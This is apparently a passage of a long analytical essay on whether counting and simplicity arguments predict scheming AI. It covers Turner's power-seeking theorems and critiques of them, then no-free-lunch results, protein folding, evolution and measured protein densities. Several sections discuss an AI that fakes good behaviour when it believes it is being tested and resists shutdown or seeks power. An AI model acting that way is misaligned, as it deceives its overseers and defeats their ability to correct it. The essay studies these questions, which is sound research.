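Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody alone can't support such a low figure, because it removes a reason to expect scheming without giving a reason to expect its absence. They do sketch some reasons to expect its absence. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue that it could now escape. This claim about inductive bias is much more relevant than any count, but they give it only a few lines.

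### Indifference and Bertrand's paradox

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule of giving each possibility equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. The rule works for coins and dice because people make them to land on each side equally often. Even there, the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A tumbling die passes through every orientation in three dimensions, and if it were equally likely to come to rest in any of them, dice would often land on a corner. The coarsest division, into "it happens" and "it doesn't", would give any event a probability of one half.

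*Bertrand's paradox* is the standard demonstration. Draw a circle of radius 1 and, inside it, an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. A *chord* is a straight line joining two points of the circle. What is the chance that a random chord is longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three natural ways to choose one at random:

- Pick both ends at random on the circle. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The chord is longer than a side if the second end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
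- Pick a random radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The sides of the triangle lie at a distance of 1/2 from the centre, and chords nearer the centre are longer, so the answer is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within 1/2 of the centre. That smaller disc has an area of π/4, compared with π for the whole, so the answer is 1/4.

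All three methods spread probability evenly, but over different things. Geometry alone can't determine which is correct, because the question doesn't specify how to choose the chord. If someone spins a pointer twice and joins the two places where it stops, the answer is 1/3.

In an online debate in May 2026, one writer on alignment argued that counts of AI goals have the same defect. A future AI would, in the writer's view, be very complicated, and describing it by its goal is like describing a chord by its midpoint. An even spread over goals might be very uneven over network weights, and vice versa. The writer compared this to the Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa.

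Some philosophers have tried to save the principle by restricting it. Michael Huemer, for example, proposes applying it only to the variables that explain the others. Belrose and Pope don't accept this, but they suspect that many people who worry about scheming assume something similar. If an AI has a "goal slot", separate from the machinery that pursues whatever goal is in it, its goal explains its behaviour. One could then be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between behaviours, and the parody would no longer apply.

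Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces goal slots. Machinery that could serve any goal has to carry a lot of information that isn't needed for its present goal, and training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts. In their view, saying that an AI has a goal describes a pattern in its behaviour. They compare the opposite view with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's attack on natural selection. Fodor asked how evolution could have produced frogs that aim at flies when frogs that aim at small black dots would have caught just as many flies. Belrose and Pope answer that the frogs only had to do the right thing in the situations they were likely to meet, so evolution didn't have to select for one aim over the other.

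But those situations can change. One reader mentioned that fertility in South Korea had fallen to 0.78 children per woman, although natural selection shaped people to reproduce. Carlsmith adds that explicit goals sometimes explain behaviour, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. An AI that plans as people do might have goals in the same sense. Researchers would have to look at trained networks to find out how separable an AI's goals are from the rest of it.

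### Is friendliness rare on every measure?

Another participant in the 2026 debate thought that Bertrand's paradox only moves the problem from possible AIs to the many ways of spreading probability over them. Friendly AIs would be rare under almost all of these measures unless someone wrote very specific information into the measure. In a network with a quadrillion layers, for example, some of the possible weight settings would give a superintelligence, and a vanishingly small share of those would be friendly.

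The first writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments, but found the network example a more reasonable place to start and answered it with an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, since most would produce blobs of brain tissue. By the same reasoning, animals cleverer than a mouse should almost never have legs, but legs are common among them because natural selection made them from ancestors for whom legs were useful. The writer concluded that nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill people.

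No one has counted the DNA sequences, but the analogy works without an exact figure. A trait can be very rare among the possibilities and still be the normal result of selection. The analogy is less reassuring about AI because selection acted directly on legs, while training may not act directly on what an AI would do with great power. The comparison with proteins is limited for the same reason.

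The other participant is probably right that friendly systems are rare on any measure chosen without regard to training, but training puts very specific information into a system. Purely as an illustration, the participant put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10^9999, rising to about 20% if developers built it on a network trained on human data, and to about 50% after further training. Almost all of the increase comes from judgements about training, as the participant said. It is hard to believe that the last figure would have been different if the first had been one in 10^99.

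Giving up counting also has a drawback. The first writer preferred not to assign any probability when so little is known. The reply was to imagine a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence spares humanity and costs one cent if it doesn't. Anyone who would take the bet has some probability in mind. Carlsmith makes a similar point with a murder in a town of 1,000 people. Before there is any evidence, it seems reasonable to give each resident about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer, even though murderers aren't chosen by a random process like a dice roll. Counting can supply a starting point when there is nothing better, as long as one is ready to abandon it when something better is available.

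### Counting with simplicity weights

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks the parody is wrong to count functions, meaning complete tables of questions and answers. Training produces weights, and many settings of the weights can compute the same function, just as many programs can. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, while countless others memorise the points and do something else elsewhere. But a huge number of programs draw the line, because one can take the shortest and add any amount of text that has no effect.

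The addition example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a program for adding takes 1,000 bits and that the computer's memory holds a million. The other 999,000 bits can be anything, so at least 2^999,000 settings of the memory add correctly. A program that stores the 992 training answers as a list needs 14,173 bits for the answers alone, which leaves at most 985,827 bits free. Counted this way, programs that add, and so generalise, outnumber programs that store the list by at least 2^13,173 to one.

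A program of n bits gets a weight of 2^-n, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. This is why Hubinger and others treat counting and simplicity as two views of the same thing. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, explained the connection in a comment under Belrose and Pope's essay. Many more programs begin with "the goal is" than with "the goal is helpfulness", and the first phrase is also shorter. If the unfinished version takes its goal from whatever happens to be in the next part of memory, it will nearly always get a goal that nobody chose. With a million possible goals, specifying one takes about 20 bits, so a program that leaves the goal open gets 2^20 times the weight. This is about a million, the same ratio that counting the goals gives.

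Belrose objected that a weight of 2^-n strongly favours short programs, so it is not indifferent, and that neural networks are nothing like the idealised computers for which theorists devised this weighting. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Carlsmith finds that discussions of simplicity in this area are often vague about what "simple" means and how training selects for it. Hubinger would prefer to count settings of actual network weights, but says that we don't understand them well enough to do it effectively.

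An earlier talk by Hubinger shows the danger. He sorted well-behaved models into three groups, named after Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. A Christ has exactly the right values built in, a Luther follows a description of them, as Luther followed the Bible, and a Pascal could want anything but behaves well for fear of punishment. Hubinger suggested that there is essentially one Christ, several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals. But many different settings of a network's weights give identical behaviour, so there can't be only one Christ among them. Hubinger replies that the talk gave only a high-level version of the argument, and that he has always meant counts of weight settings, not of functions.

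### Does the repair restore the conclusion?

Weighting candidates by simplicity answers the parody, but it also changes what someone making the argument has to show. One reader asked what counting contributes once some candidates have far more weight than others. Suppose a coin with an unknown probability of heads comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about that probability is wrong, yet we can be about 95% confident that the probability is between 0.57 and 0.63, because the tosses have made guesses far from that range extremely unlikely, however many of them there are.

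Tosses can narrow down a coin's bias because different biases predict different tosses. Byrnes's most important point is that training data might not narrow down an AI's goals in this way. If an AI understands its situation and plans far enough ahead, giving the right answers during training may be the best way to get whatever it wants. An AI that wanted everything to be black would score as well as one that wanted to be helpful. Every goal would then fit every training example, so no number of examples could distinguish between them.

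The argument for scheming can hold even though the argument for overfitting fails. A network that overfits gets new sums wrong, so testing it on new sums exposes the problem. A schemer also answers new tests correctly, as long as it believes they are tests. If such a schemer is possible, whether training produces it or a helpful AI depends entirely on inductive bias and on the order in which training builds up the system.

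Byrnes's argument assumes a powerful AI that can already scheme, and he isn't sure that this is a good way to think about today's language models. It doesn't describe the simple game-playing networks in a later section, one of which learned to head for the end of a level instead of the coin placed there. Byrnes agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom if scheming is impossible for some other reason.

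The order in which a model develops goals and the ability to scheme also matters. Before it can scheme, its goals show in its behaviour, so training favours some goals over others. By the time it can scheme, training may already have shaped its goals. The simplicity-weighted count compares finished systems and leaves out how training produced them. Carlsmith notes that this is true of counting and simplicity arguments in general, and treats arguments about the path of training separately.

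Simplicity may not favour the schemer in any case. Leaving the goal open shortens the schemer's description, by 20 bits in the example above, but a schemer also needs machinery to work out that it should play along. An AI that is a good planner may already have most of this machinery, but it still has to run it, and a measure that counted running time as well as length would penalise that. Byrnes accepts this as evidence against scheming, though possibly very weak evidence. Carlsmith gives the extra reasoning more weight than any advantage from a simpler goal.

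Even without scheming, a preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee good goals. In the addition example, a program that adds correctly except when the first number is 4,321 might need 30 more bits than one that always adds correctly, which would make it a billion times rarer. Most errors are unlikely for this reason. But when the unwanted rule is shorter than the intended one, a preference for simplicity favors the unwanted rule. The previous section's concept of what human raters would label as happy might be such a case. The repaired argument therefore gives reason for concern, but its conclusion now depends on claims about what kinds of system are simple for a neural network and when their goals form.

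### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A different kind of count concerns what agents with various goals would do. *Instrumental convergence* is the classic idea that power helps with nearly any long-term aim, and in 2021 Turner and colleagues proved theorems that seem to make it precise.

Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one it visits. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent can either shut down for ever or walk along a corridor to one of two rooms and stay there. The three final states carry rewards of 3, 1 and 0 per step, and γ is close enough to 1 that the time spent in the corridor doesn't change which option is best. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Shutting down is best in the two where shutdown carries the 3, and taking the corridor is best in the other four. With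 99 rooms instead of two, shutting down would be best in only one assignment in a hundred.

The theorems generalise this. For each way of behaving, list the discounted number of visits to each state, and let F(s) be the set of all such lists available from state s. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), after relabelling some states, then s offers at least as many options as s′. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

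Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in s, V\*(s) is the total discounted reward from the best behaviour starting there, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. They prove that a state with more options has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, moving towards more options is optimal for most of them. "Most" means that, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the state with more options as the state with fewer. Since an agent that has shut down has only one option left, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. From this, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

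The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these results fall far short of showing that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, as the case for catastrophe requires. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Power in the theorems is just the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent could want in order to save whales or drink green tea. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who suggests that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

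He then shows that one can easily reverse the count by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. In the corridor example, eight such states against two rooms would make Dreamland the best choice in 80% of the assignments. If counting states predicts behaviour, developers can solve the shutdown problem by adding more of these states. If a sensible agent would see that they all amount to being switched off, then counting states doesn't predict behaviour. As with Bertrand's chords, the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities.

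Thorstad also objects to the shuffling. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber. Adding the options of blackmailing and murdering her raises the share of shuffles that favour a crime from a half to three quarters, but it doesn't raise his chance of committing one, because his upbringing didn't assign values to actions by shuffling them. The theorems contain no model of training, so they don't show which shuffles could easily have come about.

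This objection seems decisive against reading the theorems as a forecast, and Turner himself now calls them irrelevant counting arguments. The theorems do show that agents that resist shutdown would be the norm if training assigned rewards to outcomes without regard to what the outcomes were. Thorstad's positive case is weaker. He expects a superintelligence with imperfect training to conclude reliably that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Part of his evidence is that the language model GPT-4o refused, for good moral reasons, when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but a schemer would give the same answer.

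### An illustrative calculation

How much a low density matters depends on how strongly training favours the target. Suppose, for illustration, that acceptable systems have a density of 2^-40, or about one in 1.1 trillion. Training would then have to favour them over other systems by a factor of about 2^40, which is 40 bits of selection, to make the odds even.

Suppose next that an acceptable system is 1.1 times as likely as an unacceptable one to pass each training example. Each pass multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by 1.1, which adds log2(1.1), or about 0.1375 bits. After 291 examples the odds are even. After 1,000, training has supplied about 137 bits and the odds are roughly 2 × 10^29 to one in favour of an acceptable system, so a slight advantage on each example is enough to overcome a very low initial density.

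The calculation assumes that the examples are independent. If the thousand examples are only ten, each in a hundred different wordings, they supply just 1.4 bits, and the odds are still worse than one in 400 billion. Even a billion examples supply no bits if acceptable and unacceptable systems are equally likely to pass, because the ratio is then 1 and log2(1) is zero.

Unacceptable systems can also differ in their ratios. Suppose that nearly all of them are ordinary failures, with a ratio of 1.1, and that the rest are schemers, which pass every example that an acceptable system passes. After 1,000 examples, the ordinary failures no longer matter, and the odds depend on how common schemers were relative to acceptable systems at the start. If schemers had a density of 2^-50, acceptable systems are ahead by about 1,000 to one. If schemers had a density of 2^-30, schemers are ahead by the same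 margin, and more examples of the same kind won't change it.

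## What mathematical theory says about search in huge spaces

A search does better than picking at random only if the candidates it has tried give some information about those it hasn't. Wolpert and Macready (1997) showed in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that without such information, every search method does only as well as picking at random, averaged over all possible problems.

### No free lunch

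The theorem concerns a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is any assignment of scores to candidates. A search method is any rule for choosing the next candidate on the basis of the scores seen so far, without trying the same one twice. For any two methods a and b, and any number of tries m,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where d is any particular sequence of scores and each sum runs over all possible problems f. A program that always moves to better neighbours therefore finds high scores no faster, on average, than one that always moves to worse neighbours.

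An example with three candidates shows why. Suppose A, B and C are arranged in a row and each scores 0 or 1, so there are eight possible problems. Two searchers are looking for a 1. One tries A and then B, and the other tries A and then C.

| Scores of A, B and C | A then B finds a 1 | A then C finds a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 001, 011, 111, 110, 100 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 010, 101 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
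| All eight | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

In the first six problems, the score changes at most once along the row, so neighbours tend to have the same score. A searcher who knows this and finds a 0 at A should try C next, because C has a 1 in two of the three remaining problems and B has a 1 in only one. If 010 is also possible, B and C are equally likely to have a 1, so the score at A doesn't help the searcher choose between them.

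Averaging over all problems has the same effect on a larger scale. For every problem in which good candidates lie close together, the average includes all those with the same scores in a different order. Most of these are noise, and fewer than one problem in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than a plain list of its scores. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) shows that this effect holds exactly when shuffling the scores among the candidates never makes a problem more or less likely. Turner's power-seeking theorems in the previous section shuffle rewards among states in much the same way.

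Real problems rarely meet this condition, and Wolpert and Macready don't claim otherwise. They show that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on, and they warn that knowing the problems have some structure is no reason to trust a particular method. For example, someone who knows only that the eight problems above are not equally common can't tell whether to try B or C next. If 010 and 101 are the common ones, B is the better choice.

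If the theorem showed that AI developers would fail to build aligned systems, it would also show that they would fail to build competent ones, since averaged over all possible problems, no training method produces a competent system. Training does produce competent systems, so its methods must match at least some of the structure of the tasks.

### Bias towards a target

Montañez and colleagues measure the match by a search's *bias* towards a target, defined as the search's average chance of success per try minus the target's density. A search with zero bias succeeds as often as drawing at random.

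Bias towards one target also requires bias against others. Suppose a prize is in one of four boxes, and a searcher opens the first box with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Choosing uniformly at random would give each box a probability of 0.25, so the bias is +0.45 for the first box and −0.15 for each of the other three, which adds up to zero. The searcher does better than chance if the prize is in the first box and worse if it is in any other.

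Montañez and colleagues also limit how often outside information can help. For a target of density p, the probability that an information source gives a chance of success of at least q per try is at most (p + bias)/q. If p is one in a million, q is one in ten and the bias is zero, at most one source in 100,000 is that helpful. This is correct, but people disagree about whether the bias is zero for AI. Developers choose training data for its relevance to what they want, but it is an open question whether that data favours an aligned system or only a capable one.

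Another of their theorems shows that few of the possible ways of spreading probability over the information sources favour the target, unless the sources are already favourable on the whole. But nobody picks one of these ways at random, so we can learn as little about AI from the theorem as from the claim in the 2026 debate that friendly AI is rare on almost every measure.

### Giving simple problems more weight

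In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter object to treating all problems as equally likely. If they were, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Lattimore and Hutter prefer to give simpler problems more weight, roughly as Hubinger does when he counts programs. They prove that some learning method does better than chance under this weighting, although they call the result "extremely weak".

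A more useful result applies to a learner that always picks the simplest rule that fits its training examples. If the true rule takes K bits to describe and the learner trains on m examples, a small and well-mixed sample of all the cases, it gets a fraction of at most about 2K/m of the remaining cases wrong. For a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 examples, that is about 2%. No computer can run this learner exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of everything, but the result shows that a general preference for simplicity can be enough for learning.

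But the sample has to be well mixed. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the 16 binary strings from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. If a learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule is "always 0", which is right for those eight and wrong for the other eight. A random half of the strings would very likely have led it to the right rule. Developers who can't safely test a system in situations where it could seize power have a similar gap in their sample.

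Simplicity helps much less when the task is to find the best candidate. Everitt and colleagues prove that some methods then have an advantage, but that the expected number of tries still grows in proportion to the size of the space. The reason is that needle-in-a-haystack problems are simple to describe but hard to solve. With N candidates, giving the needle's position takes only about log2(N) bits, but every method needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average to find it, because each failure rules out only one candidate.

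Everitt and colleagues see little reason for pessimism, because the constant of proportionality may be tiny. For a search program 100 bits long, their proof guarantees a constant of only about 2^-100. However, they conclude that simplicity alone can't measure how hard a problem is to search.

### Guessing a key

A good cipher is designed to make its secret key very hard to find by guessing. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, so guessing it takes about 2^127 (1.7 × 10^38) tries on average. At a trillion tries a second, this would take about 5 × 10^18 years.

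If an attacker could check each bit of a 128-bit key separately, 128 tests would be enough to find it. If the attacker could only check 32 bits at a time, finding the key would take at most 4 × 2^32 tries, about 17 billion, which an ordinary computer can run in minutes. The density of the target is one in 2^128 regardless of how the attacker can check guesses.

Designers of ciphers therefore try to ensure that a key with one wrong bit gives output as garbled as a key with sixty wrong bits. They also have to watch for accidental hints. A program that checks a password one character at a time, and stops at the first mismatch, takes slightly longer to reject a guess that has more correct characters at the start. An attacker who can measure the delay can find the password one character at a time, much as the burglar opens Simon's faulty lock.

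### Levinthal's paradox

Proteins show that a little credit for partial progress can be enough for a search to succeed. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and in the 1960s the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that it couldn't find this shape by trying every possibility. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) gives the usual illustration, a chain of 101 amino acids joined by 100 bonds. If each bond can be in three states, the chain has 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. Trying them all at 10^13 shapes a second would take about 10^27 years, yet proteins fold in seconds or less.

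Zwanzig and colleagues resolve the paradox with a deliberately simple model. Each bond is either correct or incorrect and switches between the two at random, independently of the others. Incorrect bonds become correct at a rate k1, and correct ones become incorrect at a rate k0. For a chain of N bonds, the average time until all are correct at once is roughly

T ≈ (1 + K)^N / (N × k0), where K = k0/k1 = 2 × e^(−U/kT).

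Here U is the extra energy of an incorrect bond, and kT is the typical energy of random heat motion. The factor of 2 is there because each bond has two incorrect states.

With no energy penalty, K is 2 and the numerator is 3^100, the total number of shapes. At the switching rates Zwanzig and colleagues chose, the formula gives a folding time of about 8 × 10^28 years. With a penalty of 2kT, K falls to 0.27, the numerator falls to 1.27^100, or about 2.5 × 10^10, and the folding time falls to about one second.

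This modest penalty raises the share of time that a single bond is correct from 33% to 79%, a gain of about 1.24 bits. Over 100 bonds, the gain adds up to 124 bits, nearly enough to specify a cipher key. The process requires no information about which complete shape is right, because each bond responds only to its own energy.

But the time still grows exponentially with length. For 200 bonds, the search takes about 380 years at the same penalty and about a hundredth of a second at a penalty of 3kT. A small bias can make a huge space searchable, but the bias needed depends on how many parts have to be right together.

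The model also assumes that the correct state is favoured at each bond separately, and this is its most important assumption. If all the incorrect shapes had the same energy, the protein would have to find the correct one by chance, like a ball rolling around a flat golf course with a single hole. The biophysicist Martin Karplus wrote in *The Levinthal paradox* (1997) that researchers had come to see a bias towards the folded state, over much of the range of shapes, as an essential part of the answer. With such a bias, a protein can reach the right shape by many routes, so the explanation doesn't require a special pathway.

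### When evolution needs exponential time

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues ask how long a population needs to find a gene with a new function. They distinguish *polynomial* time, which grows like a fixed power of the gene's length, from *exponential* time, which grows by a roughly constant factor with each added letter and soon becomes impractically long.

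The basic model has a broad target, since any sequence close enough to an ideal sequence counts as a success. All other sequences are equally fit. Suppose at least half the letters have to match the ideal. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence matches at about a quarter of its positions. For a gene of 1,000 letters, about one random sequence in 10^64 matches at half or more.

Mutation without selection tends to undo progress towards the target. In a sequence that is nearly half right, a random mutation hits a correct letter about half the time and always spoils it. It hits a wrong letter about as often but corrects it only one time in three. Harmful changes are about three times as common as helpful ones, so the sequence drifts back towards a quarter right. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the expected time to reach the target is exponential whenever the target requires a closer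 match than a random sequence would have, even if the search starts only a few steps from the target.

Running a polynomial number of searches in parallel still gives almost no chance of success in polynomial time if they all start far from the target. Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, speeds up discovery by at most a factor proportional to the gene's length. The search time may remain exponential even if there are many randomly scattered targets, each surrounded by a slope that selection can climb, because a population first has to find one of the slopes.

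Chatterjee and colleagues propose a solution that they call a *regeneration process*. An organism sometimes copies a gene by accident, and the spare copy is free to change. If the original gene is already close to one with the new function, repeated copying provides a steady supply of good starting points. Suppose a 1,000-letter copy needs two particular changes. Two random mutations will supply both about once in 4.5 million attempts, whereas a random sequence would match one exact target about once in 10^602. Most copies drift away from the target and fail, but a polynomial number of attempts is enough for one to succeed. Their argument requires both that the starting point is close and that evolution can return to it repeatedly.

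These results show that evolution takes exponential time when selection gives no guidance over most of the space and nothing supplies good starting points, but not that it usually takes that long. In a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, described in *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011), testing every possible organism up to size N takes about 2^N mutations, but building on earlier successes takes between N^2 and N^3. For N = 100, that is about 10^30 mutations compared with at most about a million, ignoring constant factors.

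### Mutation that follows the slope

Even crude trial and error can follow a gradient without calculating it. In *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (2026), Whitelam studies one of the simplest evolutionary programs. It makes several copies of a list of numbers, such as a network's weights, adds a little random noise to each, and keeps the best copy if it is at least as good as the original. He proves that when the changes are small and the landscape is smooth, the program moves along the gradient on average.

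Each random change has a part along the slope and a part across it. For a tiny change, only the part along the slope affects the score, so selection keeps changes that lower the loss. The parts across the slope are as likely to point one way as the other, so they cancel out over many runs. For instance, if the loss is x² + 3y² and the search is at x = 1 and y = 1, the gradient is (2, 6), so the average step reduces y three times as much as x. Whitelam confirmed the match with gradient descent in simulations on this loss and on a small network with 241 parameters. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that an equation for natural selection from the 1970s already has the form of gradient ascent, so the connection isn't limited to computer programs.

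Random mutation is slower than gradient descent because the sideways noise wastes effort. Whitelam finds that the size of the slowdown depends on how the landscape curves, and estimates it as 2π times the sum of the curvatures in all directions, divided by the largest one. If a billion directions all curve equally, mutation is about six billion times slower. In neural networks, a few directions curve sharply and most are nearly flat. If the curvatures fall off as 1, 1/2^1.3, 1/3^1.3 and so on, which is within the range researchers have observed, the slowdown never exceeds a factor of about 25, however many parameters there are. With an exponent of 0.8, at the less favourable end of that range, it would be about 2,000 for a billion parameters.

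Whitelam calls this estimate a plausible scaling argument for real networks, since it assumes a bowl-shaped landscape, which real networks may not have. The theorem about the average direction is firmer, but it establishes only where small steps lead. A search that follows the slope can get stuck at a local peak of fitness, and on flat ground it has no slope to follow. Whitelam's result is therefore compatible with the exponential search times that Chatterjee and colleagues found.

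### Hard in the worst case

Computer scientists often measure a problem's difficulty by its hardest instances, which may be very different from the ones people need to solve. The standard example is *satisfiability*. An instance is a list of conditions, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false", on variables that can each be true or false. The task is to set the variables so that every condition holds. In the version called 3-SAT, each condition involves at most three variables.

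With 1,000 true-or-false variables, there are 2^1000 possible settings. Suppose the conditions are that x1 is true, that x2 is true if x1 is, that x3 is true if x2 is, and so on. Only one setting works, but a program can find it in 1,000 steps by filling in each value once the earlier ones determine it. Practical solvers combine this kind of deduction with guessing, and use wrong guesses to derive new conditions. Engineers use them to check designs for chips and software, sometimes with millions of variables. The search for a cipher key can also be written as a satisfiability problem, but if the cipher is good, the same solvers fail to find the key.

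The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was a conjecture about the worst case, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. It held that any method for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest instances with n variables, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude research model found the core algorithm without human input.

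The refutation has no bearing on practical speed. Solvers were already fast on ordinary instances when most experts believed the hypothesis, and its refutation has not made them faster on hard ones. A hypothetical running time of 2^√n would also have refuted the hypothesis, but it still means about 10^30 steps for 10,000 variables. The actual algorithms are much less practical than that. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates that OpenAI's method is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the result also does not show that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers can be solved in polynomial time.

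### Is learning human-like behaviour intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue from worst-case hardness that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required would become infeasibly large as situations became more complex. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as time allows and must find a program of limited size that behaves as a human might, somewhat more often than chance. They prove that a fast method that always succeeded at this would also solve an *NP-hard* problem, meaning one at least as hard as satisfiability. The proof doesn't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis doesn't affect it.

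In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. It requires the learner to handle arbitrary patterns of situations and behaviour, including ones built to encode hard puzzles. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy added that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the inductive biases of actual learning systems.

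This reply seems right. If the proof ruled out learning human behaviour, much the same reasoning would rule out learning to recognise cats, because a learner that had to handle every possible labelling of pictures would also fail. Van Rooij and colleagues could still say that today's systems aren't truly human-like. But a trained model found a new algorithm for 3-SAT on its own, so the theorem is a poor guide to which demanding abilities training can produce.

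### Does alignment have the right structure?

The same caution applies to any attempt to prove that alignment is unreachable or easy. Each theorem assumes a given landscape, and nobody knows the landscape for alignment. Where developers can score behaviour, the landscape may be more like that of protein folding, with many small improvements that training can reward separately. Where they can't, it may be more like the flat ground around Chatterjee's target. But gradient descent doesn't move across flat ground at random, as mutations do. Training that improves scored behaviour also changes unscored behaviour, and none of these theorems predicts whether the unscored behaviour gets better or worse.

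The regeneration process is perhaps the closest parallel to current practice. Developers can save a set of pretrained weights and restart from it as often as they can afford. If those weights are only a few steps from an aligned system, many attempts might find one even if most fail. But natural selection favors a spare gene once it starts to work, because the organism leaves more offspring. Developers would need a way to distinguish an aligned system from one that merely passes their tests. Without it, they couldn't identify an aligned system even if one of their attempts produced it.

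## Laboratory measurements of how common working genes and proteins are

Proteins provide the best-measured example of a search through a space too large to list. They are built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, so a protein 300 amino acids long has 20^300 possible sequences, or about 10^390. Random sampling has almost no chance of finding any particular one. In 1970, the biologist John Maynard Smith argued that natural selection can still work in such a space, provided that working proteins lie one change away from other working proteins. He compared evolution to a word game that turns WORD into GENE one letter at a time, through WORE, GORE and GONE, with a real word at every step.

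His condition concerns only a protein's neighbours, the sequences that differ from it in one place. A chain of 300 amino acids has 300 × 19 = 5,700 of them. If only one in a thousand works, the chain has about six working neighbours, and a lineage can keep moving even if working proteins are a minute share of all sequences. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* (Johnston, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers rely on this in *directed evolution*. They take a protein that already does a little of what they want, change it at random, test the variants and repeat with the best one. Many projects fail at the start because nobody can find a protein with any measurable activity to improve, and finding one is harder when working sequences are rarer. Once engineers have a starting point, the connections between working sequences affect how far the search can get.

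### Drawing sequences at random

The most direct way to measure density is to make many random sequences and see how many do a given job. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak tested random chains of 80 amino acids for the ability to bind ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. They kept each protein attached to the RNA that encoded it, exposed the mixture to ATP fixed to a solid support, and copied the RNA of the proteins that stuck. *The Legend of ATP* reports that repeated rounds of this selection produced four families of ATP-binding proteins from 6 × 10^12 starting sequences. Keefe and Szostak estimated the density at about one in 10^11. Dividing four by the number of starting sequences gives roughly one in 10^12, but that counts only the binders that survived every round. At the estimated density, about 10^93 of the 10^104 possible chains would bind ATP.

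Working sequences are more common for easier tasks. *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* describes an experiment in which 16 of 22 million random short chains, or about one in a million, bound to a particular antibody. A gentler wash would have left more chains attached, so the measured frequency depends partly on how strict the test is.

Frumkin, Vassallo and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of antiphage functions from random sequence libraries*, looked for random genes that protect the bacterium *E. coli* from T4, a virus that kills it. They made two libraries of about 100 million genes each, with 50 random codons (the three-letter units of DNA that specify amino acids) in every gene. They put the genes into *E. coli* and exposed the cells to T4. Some cells survived because of a mutation in their own chromosome, so the researchers moved the survivors' random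 genes into fresh cells and infected those too. About one in 280,000 genes passed both rounds in the first library (358 genes), and about one in 22,000 in the second (4,516 genes).

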